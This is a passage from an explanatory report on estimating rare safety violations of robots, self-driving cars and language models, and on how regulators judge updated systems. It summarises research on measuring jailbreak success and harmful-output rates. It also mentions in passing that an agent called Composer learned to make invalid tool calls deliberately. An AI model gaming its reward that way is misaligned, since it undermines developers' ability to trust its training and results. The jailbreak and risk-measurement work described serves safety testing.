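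In *PrimeSim* (2026), an existing world model underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, while the paper's own model was off by 2.8 points on average. An error of that size is small enough for choosing between most of those policies, but it is 28 times a violation limit of 1 in 1,000. Both *DreamTrue* and *PrimeSim* measured error against a physics simulator, so their figures don't include the difference between that simulator and the physical system.

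World models are better for finding dangers than for ruling them out. The Gemini Robotics Team edited images of scenes to add hazards, then looked for unsafe behaviour in videos generated from them. In one video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team then built the scenes with props and saw the real robot do the same, which proves that its policy can behave unsafely. Videos without failures are much weaker evidence of safety, because the episodes lasted only eight seconds, the world model handled contact with small objects poorly, and in one video an object appeared out of nowhere.

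### What an update does to the gap

A measured gap between simulation and reality applies only to the version of the policy that the tester measured. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) defines the gap as an average over the situations that a policy visits, so updating the policy can change the gap even if the simulator and the world stay the same. Suppose a simulator is wrong only about a loading ramp, which a delivery robot uses on 1 trip in 1,000. There is a 74% chance that 300 paired trips never include the ramp. If they don't include it, and an update then sends the robot over the ramp on half of its trips, the earlier pairs will not reveal the simulator's error.

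Training in simulation can lead a policy to rely on the simulator's errors. If the simulated floor has too much grip, braking late saves time and never causes a collision in simulation, so training rewards it. Paired trials of the old version, which braked early, would make the simulator look more accurate than it is for the new version, which brakes late.

The correlation of 0.995 in *Sim2Val* may not hold after an update either, because the same driving policy produced both the recorded and the simulated drives. An updated policy may leave the recorded path, and the simulator then has to generate views that no camera recorded.

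A developer therefore needs fresh real trials after an update, but older data can reduce the number needed. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict real results from simulations and records of earlier versions, which need not be paired. They then correct its predictions using real trials of the current version that were held out of training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, equivalent to having up to 1.6 times as many new trials. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are biased, provided the trials used for the correction are a random sample of real use.

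Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, uses simulation only to train each new version and takes all its evidence from real records of the current version. It reweights those records as in Thomas and colleagues' procedure and releases the new version only if the upper bound on that version's average cost is below a limit. One error budget covers all future updates. After a rejection, the next candidate can reuse the same records, and after a release, the successful test's error allowance carries over to the next test. A bad simulator produces candidates that need more real data or never pass, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

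In three test environments with deliberately optimistic training simulators, Dejavu stayed within its safety guarantee and improved the policy more than the other safe methods did. Thomas and colleagues' procedure was also safe but hardly improved the policy. The "real" environments in these tests were also simulated, and the guarantee assumes that the real environment does not change.

The guarantee also limits an average cost, and rare violations still take a lot of real data. Tangri and Calliess show that a test needs, on average, at least

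2 × ln(1/α) × Γ/s

recorded episodes, where α is the permitted error, Γ is the largest possible weighted cost minus the limit, and s is how far the candidate's true cost lies below the limit. Suppose each violation costs 1, the weights can be as high as 10 and the limit is 1 violation in 1,000 trips. A candidate with half that rate then needs at least 2 × 3.0 × 10/0.0005, or about 120,000, recorded trips to pass at 95% confidence.

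Some work tries to map where a simulator is wrong. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the simulation gap separately for each state, which could show a developer which states the robot should avoid after an update. But the paper compares a mathematical model with a detailed simulator rather than with hardware.

A developer can also watch for changes in the gap after release by replaying each real trip in the simulator. Suppose the largest shortfall in 299 paired trips with the old version was 12 cm, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of trips with a larger shortfall. If the gap has not changed, the chance that four or more of the new version's first 100 trips have a shortfall above 12 cm is less than 2%. Four such trips are therefore good evidence that the update has made the simulator less accurate for this robot, even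 if the robot has not yet come too close to anyone.

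## How are very rare violations estimated in simulation?

A simulator can run far more trials than a physical robot, but plain sampling still needs too many of them when the violation is very rare. The standard error of an estimated violation rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is about

1/√(np)

where n is the number of trials and p is the rate. Since np is the expected number of violations, an error of 10% takes about 100 violations. At a rate of 1 in a million, that means 100 million trials. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, spent about 936 hours on roughly 3,500 simulated laps of a driving route, using several cloud servers. At that pace, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

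### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then gives each result a weight to correct for this. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The estimated violation rate is

(1/n) × Σ vᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where vᵢ is 1 if run i contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is right on average as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a violation can happen.

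Suppose a child runs out in front of a delivery robot on 1 trip in 10,000, and the robot then gets too close to the child 1% of the time. If nothing else causes violations, they occur on 1 trip in a million. The developer simulates 20,000 trips and makes a child run out in half of them.

| Kind of trip | Share of real trips | Share of simulated trips | Weight | Violations | Violations × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
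| Child runs out | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.02 |
| All others | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.02 by 20,000 gives 1 in a million. The standard error is about 10%, the same as from 100 million ordinary trips.

In a longer simulation, as with recorded episodes, a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its random choices. Here the ratios describe the traffic around the agent, not the agent's own actions, so the tester can treat the agent as a black box. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applied this kind of testing to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. It estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods require.

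### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the situations as they are and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a robot must stay at least 50 cm from people, it has to come within 3 metres of someone before it can come within 2 metres, and so on. The probability of a violation is the product of the probabilities of each step:

P(violation) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(violation | last level)

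Suppose the levels are 3 metres, 2 metres, 1.5 metres, 1 metre, 75 cm and finally 50 cm. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Run 10,000 trips, and save the simulator's full state whenever the robot first comes within 3 metres of a person.
2. Start 10,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random events from there on, and save the state whenever the robot first comes within 2 metres.
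3. Repeat for the remaining distances.
4. Multiply together the fractions of runs that reached each level.

If a tenth of the runs reach the next level at each of the six stages, the estimate from 60,000 runs is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. The standard error would be about 7% of the estimate if the runs were independent. It is larger in practice because runs that start from the same saved state tend to have similar outcomes.

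The developer can fix the levels beforehand or let the program choose them during the test. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes adaptive versions that typically keep a fixed fraction of the runs, choosing those that got furthest. Either way, the method needs a score that rises as a violation gets closer. Distance to the nearest person is a poor basis for that score if a robot mostly hits people who step out of doorways, since those people aren't close to it until the last moment.

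### Results for vehicles and robots

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a neural network trained to make simulated traffic dangerous. The network controls when a nearby vehicle should make a risky manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The rest of the time, all vehicles drive as they do in recorded traffic.

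Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because most moments of driving contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues' dense version removes those moments from the training data and connects the critical ones. In a simpler task, where the network was trained only to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do when trained on all the data.

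On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives in natural traffic and 3.2 of every 1,000 in the trained traffic, so a crash in the trained traffic had an average weight of about 1/20,000. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 drives in the trained traffic to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in natural traffic. If every crash had had the same weight, about 9,300 drives would have been enough, so the uneven weights made the test about ten times longer.

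They also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

Liu and colleagues (2026) use a related method, in which a program picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash at each moment and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable. The program estimates the danger from how a human driver would cope in the test car's place (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Part I*). In simulation, the open-source driving system Autoware had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

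That rate is high enough to estimate by plain sampling, which would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. Importance sampling matters more for a car as safe as a human driver, because plain sampling would need 33 million miles to produce 100 crashes. The tests also gave Autoware the true position of every object instead of using its perception system, so the result leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect an object.

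He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling to measure the effect of updates. They trained a network to predict which terrain would make a simulated four-legged robot fail, and tested the robot on such terrain more often. With about 120,000 runs for each version, the estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000. In 681 runs the old version failed and the new one succeeded, whereas plain sampling would have produced only about 43 failures of the old version in total. The update also introduced new failures, since in another 335 runs the new version failed and the old one succeeded.

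He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials of a real robot arm putting a banana on a plate. The effective sample size of weighted trials is

(Σw)²/Σw²

which equals the number of trials if all the weights are equal. Here it was only 12.4. The updated system had an estimated failure rate of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%.

The same kind of risk network chose the training situations, switched between the old and new policies during use, and chose the test situations. A danger the network fails to detect could therefore go uncorrected in training and appear only rarely in the test. He and colleagues note that their intervals for the robot arm don't include uncertainty about the network.

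### Results for language models

For a language model, the tester can change the model instead of the situations. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made unsafe copies of models by adding a vector to their internal activations. They sampled answers from a copy and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

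Suppose the original gives a harmful answer to a request 1 time in 10,000, and the copy does so 1 time in 5. If all harmful answers have the same weight, that weight is 1/10,000 divided by 1/5, or 1/2,000. If 100 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, their weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison excluded requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers, so it did not check the lowest estimates. One of these was 5 in a trillion, for a request to the model Phi-4 about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated rate for a rewording of that request was 1.5 in 1,000. The rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the rate for a type of request.

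The method requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering. An agent's task can take many steps, so the importance weights could become as uneven as those of long recorded episodes.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied a form of multilevel splitting to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. There is no obvious way to measure how close a prompt is to being a jailbreak, so they computed a score from the internal activations of an AI judge. They first tried learned scores on a network that reads handwritten digits, where plain sampling gave an error rate of 0.40%. Splitting gave 0.96% with a conventional score and between 0.40% and 0.41% with the learned scores.

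For jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues assumed that as few as 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker. They calculated reference rates by multiplying a measured attack success rate by the assumed share of attackers, so they did not observe jailbreaks at the low rates being estimated. Their estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%.

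The method's formal guarantee also protects against overestimates, which are less dangerous than underestimates. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value, but the guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how likely the riskiest request in a much larger deployment is to produce a given behaviour. They measure this probability for each test request, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend. In their model, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

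Suppose the worst of 100 requests typically produces dangerous instructions 1 time in a million (10^6), and the worst of 1,000 does so 1 time in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast assumes it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of requests | Probability for the worst request |
|---|---|
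| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested such forecasts on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the observed value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. They also used 1,000 test requests to forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment would contain a specific harmful sentence, and these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

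These results are useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but a factor of 20 is too imprecise to show that a rate is below a strict limit. The test and deployment requests also came from the same distribution, and the deployments had at most a few hundred thousand requests, which Cursor Tab would receive in about two minutes.

### Searches that find failures without counting them

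Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. A reinforcement learning program controls the simulated environment and earns more reward for causing a failure through likely events than through unlikely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes applying the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The search found several types of near-collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case.

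A search like this does not estimate how often failures occur. Suppose it finds a chain of events with a probability of 1 in a billion that ends in a collision. The collision rate is 1 in a billion if that is the only such chain, but 1 in a million if there are a thousand equally likely ones in total. The search could return the same chain in both cases.

Other studies report what share of the safety-critical scenarios their search covered. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tested Baidu's Apollo driving system and covered 84%. That figure measures how thorough the search was, so it would stay the same if those scenarios became ten times more common on the road. Jones and colleagues point out that searches can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, and can miss behaviour by looking in the wrong place.

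### Errors that the error bars leave out

An estimate from importance sampling or splitting applies to the simulator's distribution of situations. If children run out on 1 trip in 10,000 in the simulator but 1 in 2,000 in reality, the delivery robot's true violation rate is five times the estimate, but the standard error is still 10%. This mismatch can occur even if the simulator gets the robot's physics right.

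The developer can check the distribution by counting events that are common enough to observe. If the simulator's distribution implies that children run out 10 times in 100,000 trips, but they ran out 50 times in 100,000 real trips, the distribution is wrong. Liu and colleagues made a similar check for human driving. Their simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. But this match doesn't show that people would behave the same way around a self-driving car.

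The estimate can also miss a whole type of failure. Suppose the robot also breaks the rule on 1 ordinary trip in a million, for a reason unrelated to children. The true rate is then 2 in a million. There is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 ordinary trips in the simulation would include such a violation, so the developer would almost certainly still report about 1 in a million, plus or minus 10%. By the rule of three, finding no violations in those 10,000 trips is compatible with a violation rate on ordinary trips of up to 300 in a million.

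In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), Arief, Huang and colleagues warn that importance sampling can underestimate a learned system's failure rate without any diagnostic revealing the error. They instead propose learning the shape of the failure region and calculating bounds on the rate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an artificial example with three separate failure regions, where an adaptive sampler can easily miss the third and produce a biased estimate.

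Several checks can reveal a missed failure:

- **The average weight.** Over all runs, with or without violations, the weights should average about 1. If the simulation leaves out rain, and 10% of real trips are in the rain, they average 0.9. However, leaving out a situation that occurs on 1 trip in 10,000 lowers the average only to 0.9999, which is too small a change to notice.
- **A separate failure search.** If stress testing finds a type of failure that never appeared in the weighted runs, the estimate may be too low.
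- **A planted fault.** The developer can give a copy of the agent a fault with a known violation rate and see whether the method recovers that rate.

### When the sampler is older than the agent

An update can make a sampler misleading by changing how the agent fails. Suppose an update to the delivery robot reduces violations when a child runs out from 1% to 0.1%, but introduces a fault that causes a violation on 1 ordinary trip in 100,000. The true violation rate rises from 1 to about 10 in a million trips. If the developer repeats the old test of 20,000 trips, it has a 90% chance of missing the new fault. The estimated rate would then fall to about 0.1 in a million, and the update would appear to have made the robot safer.

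If the test does catch one violation on an ordinary trip, that violation's weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, ten times too high. A single violation that contributes most of an estimate is therefore a sign that the sampler is drawing too many of the wrong kinds of trips.

Splitting has the same weakness if the score no longer matches how the agent fails. When Wang and colleagues moved to a different style of jailbreak, their estimate was off by about 42%. Recalibrating with new labelled examples reduced the error to 2.9%. They had changed the attacks, not the model, but a model update could also change how the score relates to real violations.

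A sampler that doesn't depend on one version's weaknesses should stay useful for longer as the agent is updated. Liu and colleagues' program rates danger by how well a human driver would cope, so its ratings don't go out of date when the car is updated, although it may miss mistakes that no human would make. Feng and colleagues reused their trained traffic on a second driving model without retraining it, and got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster than with natural traffic. That is encouraging, but the two driving models may share weaknesses that an updated agent would not have.

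The developer can also run a new failure search on each version, retrain the sampler on the failures it finds, and see whether the estimate changes. *Adaptive Stress Testing* includes a variant that tests one system relative to another, which could direct the search towards situations where only the new version fails.

Some plain simulated trips are still worth running, because they don't depend on a guess about where the danger lies. In the example, 300,000 plain trips would have a 95% chance of exposing the robot's new fault. If they contained no violations, they would support an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the violation rate in the simulator. Any lower figure would depend on the sampler having found every important way the new version can fail.

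## What evidence do regulators and fleet operators rely on?

Regulators mostly audit how a developer tests and monitors its system, and they rarely specify a number of trials. The robotaxi company Waymo, the operator with the best public record, publishes crash rates over hundreds of millions of miles but uses other evidence to decide whether a new software version is safe to release.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

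By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

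| Outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo recorded three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. The Poisson upper bound on the expected number of crashes is then 7.75, or 2.9 per 100 million miles, against a human rate of about 21. If the human rate is treated as exact, Waymo's average rate of serious crashes is at least 86% lower, at 95% confidence. Waymo leaves a crash out of this row until it obtains the police report, so the count could rise, but even six crashes would put the upper bound at about a fifth of the human rate.

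Estimating crash rates for human drivers involves some judgement. About 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. The human rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. American drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make an average fleet look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

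The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169, and these made up nearly half of its injury crashes. In places where front-to-rear crashes are a larger share of the human total, the overall reduction would probably be smaller. The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. None of the cities where it operates gets much snow.

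Kusano and colleagues published an earlier version of this comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, after 56.7 million miles. Citing that paper, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. The figures through June 2026 are 93% and 96%, almost unchanged even though the mileage has grown almost fivefold. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller reduction using a different measure. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to that average.

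### Which software version do the miles describe?

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, that recent miles dominate the total, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Those are good reasons to pool when estimating how driverless cars have affected road safety so far, but the latest release could still be worse than the pooled average.

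The fleet is now large enough to test single releases against human drivers for the more common harms. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles through March, so Waymo drove about 50 million in the three months to March, or roughly 4 million a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over 4 million miles, and Waymo averages fewer than three. Eight or fewer in a week on the whole fleet would show at 95% confidence that a new release was safer than human drivers. Serious crashes are rarer, so testing for them takes longer. A release no better than human drivers would have about a 43% chance of having none in its first week. Over a full quarter, human drivers would have about 11, and five or fewer would be enough to show that the release was safer.

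However, checking that a fleet is safer than human drivers is a weak test for drift. A release that doubled Waymo's injury rate would still pass the weekly test about 90% of the time.

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it has driven too few miles. Its total is close to the RAND study's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and the fleet has already been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. With one death, it takes about 435 million miles to show with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the national rate RAND used (4.74 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). That national rate includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

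Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This suggests that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people now, but human crashes include no examples of mistakes that only the software would make.

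### What a crash record leaves out

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 such cases that school year, some after Waymo had begun to update the software. The fleet had driven 127 million miles by the end of September.

None of these cases injured anyone, so they did not affect the crash rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a stopped school bus once in 100,000 miles and illegally passes it 1 time in 20, and that 1 in 1,000 of those passes injures a child. In 127 million miles, the fleet would meet 1,270 stopped buses and illegally pass about 64 of them, but the expected number of injuries would be 0.06. The crash record would almost certainly look the same with or without the fault. Finding the fault requires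 counting the illegal passes themselves, which a school district did here with cameras on its buses.

The recall shows that a low rate for one kind of event is poor evidence about a different kind, though it doesn't refute the low injury rate.

### Road rules built around a safety case

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a United Nations forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One of the rules' two legal forms is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries then have to write into national law. According to the session records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), 12 parties including China, the EU and the United States voted to establish it on 24 June.

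UN Regulation 185, the parallel text for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot come into force before the end of January 2027.

Both texts depend on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass marks. Manufacturers must show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, and must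 report critical occurrences after release, according to Connected Automated Driving, a European information site. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs also requires them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. An assessor could use that documentation to see where to expect a sim-to-real gap, but would still need paired trials to measure it.

Automated driving systems are required to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, without presuming that any one approach is better. The standard is hard to turn into a violation rate. Waymo compares its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulated conflicts, but it cannot calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

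A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing an automated driving system to market. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours of operation without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's total.

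No manufacturer could complete 30 million hours of driving before approval. The EU limits most types of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and 1,500 vehicles running day and night would take 2.3 years to drive that long. The footnote calls the target indicative and lets manufacturers use other metrics and methods if they can show an absence of unreasonable risk. In practice, the target serves as a goal for the safety case, and most of the evidence comes from simulation and scenario tests.

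The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited approvals possible for one use, automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. The system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The tests include placing a small object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. If the car stopped correctly once in each of eight positions, and these were random trials, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 31%. Because the positions are chosen rather than random, the tests check that the system can handle known difficulties but provide almost no bound on its failure rate.

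The 2022 regulation permits continuous learning, but a manufacturer that uses it must document how the system processes data, identify each software version, and change the identification when an update alters an approved function. The vehicle must also record which software was running during each logged event, such as a collision or an emergency stop. This record is especially useful for a learning agent because it lets an investigator match each violation to a software version.

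### Changes approved in advance

American medical device law has gone further in planning for updates. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority for a scheme like the one that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

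- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with acceptance criteria
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release changes without a new submission if they fall within the plan and pass its tests. For example, a plan might allow retraining of a program that detects strokes on brain scans, provided that any increase in missed strokes stays within a stated margin. The FDA does not set the number of test scans, so the strength of the evidence depends on the margin and sample size that the manufacturer proposes and the reviewers accept.

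The law also guards against one form of bio-creep. If a manufacturer claims that a later device is equivalent to one with a plan, it must compare the later device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under the plan. For updates to a single device, however, the protection depends on which reference version the plan specifies.

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make, so it could accommodate a device that learns in use. An authorised plan does not show that a device learns in use, however, because a manufacturer that retrains its model once a year can use the same route. The FDA noted in its 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had authorised until then typically had locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input and do not change with use.

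The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, changes the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning. Testing must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but the provider chooses their values. Under the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Vehicles and aircraft mostly remain under their own laws.

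The exemption is easier to apply to a planned recalibration than to an agent like Composer. Nobody can list in advance everything such an agent will learn from a reward, and Composer learned to make invalid tool calls deliberately. A provider could instead specify limits for every update, such as an upper bound on the violation rate and a margin for drift from the assessed version. Those limits are enforceable only if the provider runs enough trials on each version to check them.

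### Aviation freezes the model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more restrictive. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting together, also starts with models trained offline. Developers can still retrain a model, but the retrained model is a change to the approved design and needs assessment before it flies.

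Aviation regulators require that a failure that would cause a catastrophe be extremely improbable, which they interpret as less than 1 in a billion per flight hour. But they don't ask manufacturers to demonstrate that rate for software by testing, which Butler and Finelli showed is infeasible. Instead, under the software standard DO-178C, manufacturers must use more rigorous development and verification for more critical functions.

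| Rules | Must the system be frozen? | What triggers retesting or reassessment? | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU automated vehicles | No, but the manufacturer must document continuous learning | Changes to approved functions or to sensors | None, with an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
| FDA change control plans | No, but changes must stay within the plan | Every planned change, under the plan's protocol; significant changes outside it need a new submission | Proposed by the manufacturer |
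| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | A substantial modification that the provider did not specify in advance | None, with thresholds chosen by the provider |
| EASA guidance | Yes | A change to the approved model | None for software |

### Numbers or audits?

The case for auditing the process is strongest for rare and severe harms. A regulator that demanded 30 million hours without a death would keep every new driving system off the road, including those that would save lives. The manufacturer would also have replaced the tested software long before the test ended. Auditors can examine how a company handles every release, and they can ask how its software handles school buses before one of its cars encounters one. Fixed tests with published pass marks also encourage developers to train for the tests.

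An audit shows that a company followed its process, but someone still has to show that the process produces safe versions. Waymo argues that its crash record builds confidence in its process for approving releases. Statistically, each release is then one trial of that process. If a company had shipped 30 releases and good data showed that none was worse than human drivers, the upper bound on the share of bad releases would be about 9.5%, assuming that the process stayed the same and the releases were independent. This evidence is useful, but much weaker than the figure of 271 million miles suggests. Calculating the bound also requires separate results for each release, which pooled data hide.

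Requiring numerical evidence is more practical for common harms after release. A fleet that drives as many miles as Waymo's can compare a release's injury rate with the human rate within about a week. A small fleet would need longer, so a universal minimum number of trials would favour companies that already have many vehicles. A regulator could avoid this by requiring every operator to publish the violations and miles for each version, along with the resulting upper bound on the violation rate, without at first setting a limit on that bound. The EU's vehicle recorders already link each event to a software version, but operators would also have to report how far each version had driven to turn those events into rates.
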